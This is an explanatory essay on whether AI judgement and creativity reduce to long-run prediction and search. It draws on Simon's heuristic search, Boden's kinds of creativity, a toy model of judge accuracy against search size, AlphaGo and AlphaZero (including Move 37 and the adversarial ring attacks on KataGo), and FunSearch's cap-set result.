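# Whether judgement and creativity can be learned from context and search

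## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Researchers, designers and critics use "taste" to mean good judgement about what is worth doing. A scientist with taste picks a question worth two years of work, and an editor with taste knows which of five drafts to develop. Creativity is the ability to make things that are both new and valuable. People have long treated both as distinctively human and impossible to reduce to rules. AI systems now write software, prove theorems and run experiments, so an old question in psychology has become a practical one: if a machine can do most of the tasks people set it, can it also choose the tasks?

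Some AI researchers think that judgement and creativity can be learned from context and search. They see judgement, or taste, as the ability to predict distant outcomes, and creativity as success at a hard search problem. On this view, neither requires anything unique to humans, so a machine could acquire both by training on outcomes, reading material while it works, and searching enough. Critics answer that valuable ideas are too rare among possible ones for search to find, that nobody can supply the feedback a learner would need, or that taste is not prediction.

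### The terms

A garden offers an example of everything the argument needs.

*Judgement* is the ability to tell which options are worth pursuing before the result is in. A gardener with thirty seedlings and room for ten shows judgement in choosing which to keep. *Creativity* is the ability to produce something both original and effective. Franceschelli and Musolesi give this as the standard definition in psychology in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. The gardener shows creativity if she comes up with a planting scheme that nobody on the street has tried and that the neighbours then copy.

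*Search* means generating candidates, scoring them, and keeping or extending the best. The gardener moves pots around a terrace, steps back after each move, and keeps an arrangement until she finds a better one. The *search space* is all the arrangements she could make, and there are 479 million for twelve pots in twelve places. The *evaluator* is whatever scores the candidates, such as her own eye, a neighbour's opinion or a soil-testing kit. A *value function* is an evaluator that has learned to estimate the eventual outcome from an intermediate state, as when she can tell from a half-grown bed in April roughly how it will look in August. The *horizon* is the length of a task, or the delay between a choice and the result that shows whether it was good. It is six weeks for lettuce and several decades for an oak.

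Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and what the model learns this way persists. The *context* is the text and other data the model can read while it works. *In-context learning* is improvement at a task from material in the context, with no change to the weights. The gardener's schooling is like the weights, and the seed packets and the previous owner's diary on her bench are like the context. When she reads in the diary that the north bed floods and plants it differently that afternoon, her learning is like in-context learning.

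Research taste is judgement applied to research. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it in language models, follows the AI researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda in defining it as the intuitions and good judgement that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It separates strategic taste, which is used to choose a research problem, from the tactical decisions made while working on that problem. *You can't skip exploration*, an online essay, treats taste in experiments as a learned feel for the value of information. By that definition, an experiment that fails can still be an excellent choice, provided that its failure rules something out.

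### Three theses

People who argue about machine taste often defend one claim and attack another. It helps to give the claims names.

- The **identity thesis**: judgement is the prediction of long-run outcomes, and creativity is search.
- The **learnability thesis**: a machine can in principle learn both.
- The **context thesis**: a machine can learn both from material in its context, without new training.

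The identity thesis could be true and the learnability thesis false in practice, because there may be almost no data for a prediction problem. For example, a person who chooses research programmes sees perhaps a dozen through to the end. The learnability thesis could also be true without the identity thesis, since a model might copy the verdicts of good critics without predicting what happens to the works. The context thesis is the most demanding, because it entails that judgement is learnable and adds that a model with fixed weights can learn it by reading the right material.

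*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the City University of Hong Kong and Microsoft, gives the clearest recent statement of the judgement half of the identity thesis. It treats taste as "a form of long-horizon judgment", in which the advantage of the better direction appears only in later work. In its example, clean code and hasty code pass the same tests at first, and the clean code proves better only later, when every change to it is easier.

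Pan and colleagues then define good taste formally. An agent (a model that acts over many steps) has worked through a history *h* and must choose between two directions, *c*₁ and *c*₂. Each direction, followed to the end, produces evidence such as test results, which a measure *U* scores. A model with good taste picks the direction with the higher expected score, E[*U* | *h*, *c*], before seeing any of the evidence. This expected score is a value function. They apply the definition to decisions in software engineering and machine-learning research, and make no claim about creativity or art.

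Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training that makes a model's rewarded behaviour more likely), has recently argued for the creativity half of the claim. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a speech in which he described genuine discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means generating different options, testing them and keeping what works. He used this account to criticise current generative systems, arguing that imitation alone can't discover anything. So he accepts something close to the identity thesis for science, but doubts that a model trained only to imitate text meets its conditions.

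Some statements of the context thesis are less exact. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, as saying that in-context learning will fall somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. The capacity required is not absurd, since a context of 15 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) would hold 500 days of material at 30,000 tokens a day, and a new employee takes about that long to settle in. Whether a model would learn from 500 days of notes as an employee does is an empirical question that capacity alone does not settle.

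*Reinforcement learning, agency and taste*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how widely the theses can differ. It defines taste much as Pan and colleagues do, as the ability to judge whether long and uncertain projects will succeed, but argues that a learner acquires taste only from trajectories it has steered itself. The essay cites Held and Hein's experiment with two kittens, in which one walked around a chamber while the other rode in a gondola and saw the same sights. Only the kitten that walked had normal visual coordination afterwards. A language model is like the second kitten for most of its training, because it learns from trajectories it did not steer. If the essay is right, reading about other people's choices, whether in training or in the context, will not produce the deepest sort of taste. The kittens are an analogy, though, and the essay offers no experiment in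 which giving a model more control over its training improved its taste. It also calls taste "deeply subjective", with no correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with defining it as the ability to judge what will succeed.

### Where the idea comes from

Little of this is new. In the 1940s the mathematician George Pólya taught *heuristic*, the art of discovery, at Stanford, where his students included Allen Newell, later a founder of artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon, who worked with Newell for decades, recalled in a memoir on the National Academy of Sciences site (2024) that Newell came away regarding heuristic as "the art of guided search" and as central to creative thinking. Their joint programme grew from that view. In *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, a RAND Corporation report written with the programmer Cliff Shaw, Newell and Simon (1959) treated creative thinking as a special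 kind of problem solving. They distinguished it by degree, according to how novel and valuable the product is, how unconventional the thinking is, and how much motivation and persistence the work takes. The underlying processes were the same ones their programs already used on logic and chess.

Simon (1973), in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, that many problems people consider well-structured are ill-structured, and that ill-structured problems give no reason to expect a still unknown kind of problem solving. His argument addresses the obvious objection that chess has rules and a clear goal, while a novel or a research programme has neither.

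Simon (1987) went further in the report *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, arguing that scientists search heuristically through several spaces at once, including spaces of theories, experiments, instruments, representations and even problems. He held that insight is the familiar process of recognition, and that we can either drop the words "judgment", "creativity" and "genius" or define them in mundane terms, which is nearly the present form of the identity thesis.

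Simon's evidence was a set of programs that repeated historical discoveries from roughly where the original discoverers started. BACON found quantitative laws in tables of data. KEKADA simulated the research strategy Hans Krebs used to work out how the body makes urea, partly by flagging unexpected results and looking for explanations. These programs established that search can produce such results, as Simon claimed. They are weaker evidence about how anybody comes to the right starting point, because the programmers knew which discovery they were after and gave BACON data that contained a law. Simon saw this difficulty himself and compared it to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins with catching the rabbit.

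The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from evolutionary theory. In 1960 he proposed that creative thought works by *blind variation and selective retention*. A mind produces variations without knowing in advance which will succeed, and keeps the ones that meet some criterion. The variations can be blind in this sense without being random. Sutton's formula is the same as Campbell's but states the evaluation step explicitly. Campbell's version relies almost entirely on selection, while Newell and Simon's also relies heavily on heuristics that steer generation towards promising regions from the start. This difference affects how much computing power the search needs, as the arithmetic below shows.

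Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, classified creativity by the kind of novelty a process can produce. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. *Exploratory* creativity works within a conceptual space, such as sonnets or tonal music, and finds possibilities that nobody had found before. *Transformational* creativity changes the space so that previously unthinkable ideas become available.

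Geraint Wiggins formalised Boden's account mathematically in 2006. Ventura describes the formalism in *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*. It has three sets of rules, where *R* defines the conceptual space, *T* defines how to move through it, and *E* defines how to evaluate the concepts found. Together the rules yield a search function φ, which takes a set of candidates and returns another set. The process starts from the empty concept and applies φ repeatedly, so the set at step *t* is *c*ₜ = φ(*c*ₜ₋₁). After the last step, an evaluation function μ, built from *E* alone, selects the candidates worth keeping. Exploration is this process with the rules held fixed. For Wiggins, transformation is the same process one level up, where the candidates are themselves sets of rules.

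Ventura then applies the scheme to present-day generative models and finds that evaluation is nearly absent. The space and the ways of moving through it come from the training data. Evaluation happens during training, in the error that training reduces, and this error measure penalises departure from the training data. The bare model has no step at which it scores a finished work and rejects it. This is a fair description of a model that answers once and stops. It fits less well the agents that Franceschelli and Musolesi describe, which write code, test it and return an answer only when the code meets the requirements. For those agents, the tests serve as Wiggins's *E*, but evaluation is still missing in fields that have no such tests.

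Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that agents produce combinational and exploratory creativity but deny that they reach the transformational kind, because every action an agent takes, including writing a new tool, is a sample from a model of existing human language. However, a long sequence of individually ordinary steps can lead to a result no one has reached before, as they concede for combinational creativity. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, a January 2026 essay by Budd and Scarfe, goes further, arguing that creativity requires understanding and that the output of language models is largely derivative.

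### Finding problems

The oldest dispute over the identity thesis is about where problems come from. A search needs a space to search and an evaluator, and sceptics think that whoever supplied those did the creative part. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Einstein and Infeld's remark that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution".

Simon's answer was that people find problems much as they solve them, and he used his own career as an example. In 1935, as a student in Chicago, he studied how Milwaukee divided its playground money between maintenance and activity leaders. Economics had taught him that the city should spend until the last dollar on each brought the same return. Nobody in Milwaukee was doing that, and he could not see how anyone could, since no one knew how to weigh a better-kept neighbourhood against better-led games. This led him to ask how people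 decide when they cannot compute the best option, a question he worked on for fifty-two years by his own account. He found it because his training had prepared him to notice it while he was solving another problem, and nothing in the story requires a separate faculty for finding problems.

This is one anecdote that the theory's chief advocate told about himself. He admitted that he and his colleagues had not worked out which heuristics KEKADA would need to make the same discovery.

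Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi took the opposing view, that finding a problem is different from solving one. They watched how art students explored the materials and chose what to draw as they composed and drew still lifes. The essayist Scott Young, who compares the two schools, reports their main result as being that skill at finding problems, which he calls taste, was associated with later artistic success. This shows that problem finding matters and varies between people, but not that it runs on a different mechanism, because Simon's theory also lets expertise in choosing vary separately from expertise in execution. Young suspects that both sides are right. People acquire taste as they acquire other skills, but a perceptive critic may be unable to paint, and a skilled journeyman may depend on a master's judgement.

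Simon can say that a scientist searches a space of problems, but that search needs a way to score a problem before anyone has solved it, and this scoring is the judgement in dispute. In Csikszentmihalyi's later work, the score comes from the peers who decide what enters a field, rather than from the individual. If he is right, a person with good taste is predicting the verdict of other people, who may change their minds. The identity thesis survives because this is still prediction, though of something much less stable than a test result. The thesis would fail if good taste sometimes meant being right when every verdict, present and future, is wrong. Its defenders have to say that such a case is either impossible or not worth calling taste.

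### How judgement and search trade off

A small calculation shows how much a better judge helps. Suppose someone draws *N* ideas whose true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge scores every idea, and the scores are also normally distributed and have correlation *r* with true quality. The person pursues the idea with the highest score.

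An idea with score *s* has an expected true quality of *r* × *s*. This is regression to the mean. For example, a judge with *r* = 0.5 who gives an idea a score of 2 should expect its true quality to be 1. The top score among *N* ideas has an expected value of *m*(*N*), the expected largest of *N* draws from the bell curve, so the expected true quality of the chosen idea is *r* × *m*(*N*).

With 100 ideas, *m* is about 2.5, so a perfect judge picks an idea 2.5 standard deviations above average, a level about one idea in 160 reaches. A judge with *r* = 0.5 picks one 1.25 standard deviations above average, which about one idea in ten reaches. To match the perfect judge by search alone, this weaker judge needs *m*(*N*) to be about 5, which takes roughly two million ideas. A judge with *r* = 0.8 needs only about 700.

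This is because *m*(*N*) grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of *N*, while quality rises in direct proportion to *r*. For the weaker judge with 100 ideas, drawing another 100 improves quality about as much as raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.55.

| Ideas drawn | Perfect judge | Judge with *r* = 0.5 | Perfect judge, except for a freak score on 1 idea in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
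| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.00 |

The last column shows what happens when the judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. This judge is perfect except that each idea has a one in a thousand chance of getting an absurdly high score regardless of its quality. With 100 ideas, the harm is slight. With 1,000, an idea with one of these false scores is more likely than not to win, and with 10,000 it is almost certain to, so the winner is only of average quality. The best number of ideas for this judge is around 130. Searching beyond that makes the result worse, which never happens with bell-curve errors.

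Smoother heavy-tailed errors have the same effect if true quality has thin tails, because the highest scores then mostly reflect large mistakes. But true quality may have the heavier tails in research, where a few results are worth more than thousands of others. In that case, the top scores belong mostly to candidates that really are good, and more search keeps finding better ones. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much search it can support. It also matters how the judge errs on the strangest candidates, since those are the ones a large search turns up.

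*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines one part of research taste by how much it reduces search: a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing has twice the taste. In the toy model, the factor by which better judgement reduces search also depends heavily on the target. To match a perfect judge who has seen 10 ideas, the judge with *r* = 0.5 needs to see about 570, or 57 times as many. To match one who has seen 100, the same judge needs about 20,000 times as many.

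The model treats ideas as independent, so nobody can learn from the first fifty what to try next. It therefore leaves out search guided at each step by a value function, which can do far better than a judge who sees only the finished list. The model also assumes that nobody can look up true quality. Where an easy test reveals true quality, *r* is 1 and judgement only saves time.

### Whether the claim is empty

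Any behaviour can be described as search. A stone rolling downhill can be described as searching for the lowest point, and a poet who writes a perfect line at the first attempt as running a search with one candidate, which the evaluator accepted. If the term is used this broadly, "creativity is search" rules nothing out, and a machine's failure to be creative would only ever mean that it had not searched enough. Wiggins's scheme is open to this objection because a suitable choice of *R*, *T* and *E* will fit almost any output. Ventura admires the scheme but calls it too abstract to apply directly. The claim about judgement has the same problem if its defenders can choose the relevant outcome after the fact.

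The reply is that the claim becomes testable once someone fixes the space, the evaluator and the outcome in advance. If the claim is right, systems that get better at long tasks and at search should also get better at judgement, because the same ability to foresee consequences helps with all of them. If judgement did not improve while the rest did, that would count against the claim. Among the sceptics, Franceschelli and Musolesi concede that testing for transformational creativity is an open and possibly unsolvable problem, so their denial is about as hard to refute as the thesis they deny.

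In a first test, Pan and colleagues collected records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning tasks and looked for forks, points where one direction later proved better than another. Some forks came from two attempts at the same task that diverged, others from a single attempt where the agent took a wrong turn and recovered. The researchers hid everything after the fork and asked 14 models to choose the better direction. A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the two options presented in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. Two human reviewers, shown the recorded outcomes for a sample of the forks, agreed with the answer key in 170 of the 172 cases where they expressed a clear preference.

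The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Across the 11 models with usable data, scores had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. The correlation is positive, as the claim predicts, but with 11 models a conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.89. On the engineering forks, where the link should be closest, the correlation was only 0.37. The top four models on software repair scored within 4 points of one another on that test, but their judgement scores were spread over almost 11 points. Software repair is also an imperfect stand-in for long tasks.

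Average accuracy fell from 62.3% on forks where a decisive fact was already visible to 21.0% on forks that only substantial later work could settle. This is the pattern to expect from a prediction problem, which gets harder as the horizon lengthens. But letting the models reason for longer, which is a kind of search, barely improved their judgement. Accuracy changed by −0.2 points for one model and +2.2 for another, even though they spent the most reasoning on the hardest forks. Pan and colleagues suggest that the deciding evidence does not yet exist at such forks, in which case more reasoning could not uncover it, but an experiment might.

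Pan and colleagues trained a student model on the reasoning of a teacher model that had access to the outcome of each fork. After training, the student chose better on new tasks and completed more software tasks from start to finish. This supports the learnability thesis for one kind of judgement, over horizons no longer than a single agent run. The improvement came from changes to the student's weights, so the result does not test the context thesis.

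## Go and chess engines

Board games provide the strongest evidence for the claim. Between 2015 and 2017 the AI company DeepMind built a series of programs that combined a learned way of evaluating positions with search. The last of them, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) starting from the rules alone. Go had been harder to program than chess. Chess programs had long scored positions with formulas that grandmasters helped write, but Go players explain their choices with words like "shape" and "influence", which nobody had managed to turn into a good formula.

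### AlphaGo's networks and its search

AlphaGo, the first of the programs, had two neural networks. The *policy network* gives every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues (2016) trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human expert's move 57% of the time, and then strengthened it with reinforcement learning. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. It learned to do this from games the policy network played against itself.

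Neither network looks ahead. That is the job of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. A simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The program adds that position, scores it, and uses the score to update the average value of every move on the path. (AlphaGo also played a fast game to the end from there and mixed in the result, a step its successors dropped.)

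At each position on the way down, the simulation follows the move with the largest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average score of the positions reached through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total for all moves from this position, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has barely tried. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues on AlphaGo's successor, gives the formula in this form, which had hardly changed since the first version.

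Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times, *c* is 1, and there are three legal moves.

| Move | *P* | *n* | *Q* | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.185 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.165 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.167 | 0.247 |

The next simulation follows C, although A has the higher probability and the better average. If the new position at the end of that path scores −0.40, C's average falls from 0.08 to 0 and its total to 0.144, so the simulation after that goes back to A. If it scores +0.50, C's average rises to 0.15 and the search stays with C. When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits.

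### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, it put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players normally make this move, called a shoulder hit, one line lower, because on the fifth line it seems to concede too much territory underneath. Google, which owned DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

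That figure came from the policy network, and the selection formula shows how much search is needed to overcome such a low estimate. An untried move starts with *Q* = 0. If the leading move has an average value of 0.05 and *c* is 1, a move with *P* = 0.0001 gets its first visit only after about 250,000 simulations, because 0.0001 × √250,000 = 0.05. AlphaGo's settings in 2016 were different, so this only gives the scale. After the first few visits, *P* matters less and less, and the choice depends on the values of the positions that follow the move. In this case they scored well. The value network had learned from the results of self-play, so it did not penalise a move because professionals avoid it.

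*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) points out that AlphaGo had made a small threat at move 15 that professionals usually save for much later, and that the shoulder hit made that stone useful after all. AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in the area. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, was baffled for about ten seconds before he saw how the new stone worked with the 18 black stones already there. Lee took some 15 minutes to reply.

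In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) raised the possibility that chance played a part in AlphaGo's choice of the move. A later analysis suggests that its part was small. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), AI Sensei ran the position through KataGo, a stronger open-source engine, which would have played the same move after one exchange. However, KataGo learned by much the same method as DeepMind's programs, so both could make the same mistake.

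Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game against AlphaGo also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, by Google's estimate, and it led to his only win. He can't have found it by running hundreds of thousands of simulations. A large search can find a good move that was initially judged unlikely, but a player with better judgement can find one with very little search.

### Learning without human games

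AlphaGo started from human expertise, so a sceptic could say that it had borrowed its taste. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, removed the human games. It has one network with two outputs, the move probabilities *p* and the value *v*, and its weights start out random. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before every move it runs 1,600 simulations and converts the visit counts into search probabilities, π. A move that took half the visits gets a probability of one half.
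2. It chooses its move from π and plays on to the end, where the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's instant move probabilities towards those that the search produced.
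4. The new network plays 400 games against the old one. If it wins more than 55%, it generates the next batch of self-play games.

The loop works because the search usually picks stronger moves than the raw network, so the network can learn from its own search. Each round, the network comes closer to immediately choosing the moves that had taken 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from better judgement and finds stronger moves.

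After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0. During training it found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later it played previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders late, although human beginners meet this capturing sequence in their first lessons.

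Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network (54.3% against 49.0%) but was the weaker player, and the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. In Go, at least, good judgement is different from agreement with experts, and the network that learned from results had better judgement.

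Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied nearly the same procedure to all three games under the name AlphaZero. Because chess allows draws, *v* now estimated the expected result from a position, E[*z* | *s*]. This has the same form as the expected score that Pan and colleagues use to define taste. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after four hours of training. In 100 games against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 and drew the other 72. Its better judgement of positions made up for a much smaller search, of 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million.

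Stockfish, which relies on heavy search, is still rated above Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Stockfish has also used a small neural network to score positions since 2020, so both engines now rely on learned judgement, though they differ in how much of it they use on each position.

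### How much of the strength is judgement

DeepMind tested the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, with its search switched off, so that the network played whichever move it gave the highest probability. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
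| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network came within 89 Elo points of the program that beat the European champion while searching on 176 graphics processors. Adding search raised the network's rating by 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search, though Elo ratings are unreliable over such large differences.

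In later work on chess, more of the playing strength came from the network's judgement and less from search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights to predict a search-based engine's evaluation of each move. The network plays the move with the best predicted evaluation, without searching ahead. Its blitz rating on the site Lichess was 2,895, which *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes as grandmaster level. Blitz suits a player that doesn't search, because its human opponents have little time to search either. The network behind Leela is also strong without search. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), it beat a human rated above 2,100 by five games to none, although a grandmaster would be expected to do the same.

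These results suggest that training can turn search into judgement, as the identity thesis would predict if judgement is a compressed forecast of where lines of play lead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. This also limits the result, because somebody had to run the search first for the network to learn from its conclusions.

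No network has learned everything that its search can add. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a paper on Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, reported that doubling the number of simulations still added about 200 Elo points to the fully trained model. Doubling helps far more here than in the earlier bell-curve calculation because the result of each simulation affects which moves the next one explores.

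### What people have learned from the engines

A 2022 DeepMind study searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that human players use. As training went on, simple statistical probes could detect more of these concepts in the network's internal activity, and the network's piece values settled near those in chess manuals. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* objects that a probe can match a concept only on the positions in the database. If none of those positions has a square block of four queens, the probe cannot distinguish "check" from "check with no block of four queens", though the two differ in meaning.

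In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human players did not already have. They found positions that illustrated each concept and gave these to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving such positions. Four players is a small sample, and solving selected positions is easier than recognising them in a tournament game. Still, the grandmasters learned some of the engine's judgement from examples, so at least that part did not consist of unteachable detail.

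Go players also learned from engines, though less formally. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* cites evidence that their play became more accurate and more inventive after AlphaGo, particularly once they could use open-source engines and inspect the variations behind a move. The gap between the top players and the engines may now be modest. Lantz reports in *go lives* that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move at the start.

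### What the games supplied

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but it did need some knowledge of Go from people. Silver and colleagues list the rules, which let the program simulate any sequence of moves exactly; a way of scoring finished games; the grid layout of the board; and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. Human players stop when both can see who owns which parts of the board, and their scoring rules give no clear answer if a game stops earlier. DeepMind therefore chose to train the program with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position.

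Being able to simulate millions of games matters as much as clear scoring. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, on 5,000 specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. No editor could see that many novels through to publication, and there is no simulator for how readers will receive them. The engines show that judgement can be learned when outcomes are quick to produce and certain, but not how much of it could be learned from a few hundred outcomes that are slow and disputed.

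People also wrote the search procedure. DeepMind tuned some of its settings automatically, but self-play training could not replace the procedure with a different kind of search. A strong human player sometimes tests a winning line by asking why it would fail in a similar position with one pawn moved, but AlphaZero's search considers only positions that can arise from the one on the board.

The engines provide little support for the context thesis. Their weights are fixed once training ends, so KataGo can lose the same way a hundred times in a row without playing any better in the next game. Language models do learn from what they read, but in April 2026 *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that played chess at competition level by reasoning in words.

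### Positions that the engines misjudge

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won 97% of its games despite playing Go badly. Its most successful method is to let KataGo build a chain of stones that closes into a ring, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. *Adversarial policies in Go* annotates one game in which KataGo put its chances of winning above 90% by the ninth move, then fell into a trap that a human would easily see.

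More search did not fix the problem, since the attack still beat KataGo when the engine ran ten million simulations per move. One member of the team, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman engines.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* gives the attack success rate after this defence as 17.5%. Retraining the attacks raised it again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained version of the ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 KataGo, which was running 4,096 simulations a move. The developers added those positions too, and another retrained attack then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations a move. These rates are lower than the original 97%, so the defences made the attacks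 less successful but did not stop them.

*Updates and a New Run*, a post by the trading firm Jane Street on training KataGo for one famously hard problem, lists weaknesses of modern Go programs besides rings, including large-scale fights and unusual shapes. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis from the University of Alberta, tested the engine against a solver that plays certain endgames perfectly. KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches, so its judgement is an estimate even where an exact answer exists.

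Self-play explains much of this weakness. A program that plays only itself sees only the positions its own style produces, so if it never builds such rings of stones, it never practises defending them. Like the judge described earlier, KataGo occasionally gives an absurd score. Ordinary opponents rarely reach the positions where this happens, but an adversary searches for them. Judgement can still be prediction even when the prediction is wrong, but these failures show that a program can be superhuman on average and still make errors a club player would not.

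### Whether move 37 was creative

Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move, which convinced him that "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still calls the move a "single creative play", though as DeepMind's head he is not a neutral judge. By the standard definition they are right, because the move was both new to professional practice and good.

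Some objections to calling AlphaGo's play creative concern the process that produced it. The psychologist Mark Runco thinks that a creative act needs intent and authenticity, meaning that it must come from the creator's own motives, and he calls what AI systems do "pseudo-creativity". AlphaGo had no motive for playing Go. But if that disqualifies it, no result on the board could count as evidence that it was creative, and the dispute is about how to use the word "creative".

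The philosopher Marta Halina makes a more testable objection. She takes creativity in the relevant sense to mean solving new problems by drawing on a general understanding of the world, and AlphaGo could not handle even a mild variant of Go without retraining. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* accepts that the engines' skills do not transfer but still counts AlphaGo's move 37 as an authentic discovery. It describes the engines, in Boden's terms, as having exploratory but not transformational creativity.

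Franceschelli and Musolesi attribute that lack to agents only sampling from a model of human language. AlphaGo Zero complicates this explanation. It had no human games to sample from and found new corner sequences, but it was just as confined to the rules it had been given, so freedom from human data was evidently not enough. The program would also have needed a way to propose a different game and judge whether it was better. DeepMind has since used AlphaZero to explore variants of chess by retraining it on altered rules, but people chose which rules to alter.

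## Mathematics and algorithm discovery

Unlike Go, mathematics has no fixed list of legal moves, since a proof can introduce any object its author can define. But the result can often be judged as clearly as a game of Go, because a computer can run a program and measure how well it does, or check a finished proof line by line. Language models can therefore search with a reliable evaluator, and in 2026 they began to settle questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

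### Improving programs by trial and selection

A *cap set* is a collection of points, no three of them in a line, in a grid that is three positions wide in every dimension. In the card game Set, the deck is the four-dimensional grid, and a cap set is a group of cards containing no valid set. The largest such group has 20 cards. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and until 2023 its largest known cap set had 496.

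Google DeepMind's program FunSearch found one with 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) describe how in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A person first writes a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. The order comes from a short function, which at the start gives every point the same priority. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

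1. It picks earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a language model's prompt.
2. The model writes a new version.
3. An evaluator runs the program with the new function and counts the points in the cap set it builds. Versions that crash or take too long go in the bin.
4. The new version joins the database with its score and may appear in a later prompt.

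The database holds several separate populations, so one early success does not crowd out every other approach. A run used on the order of a million samples from the model.

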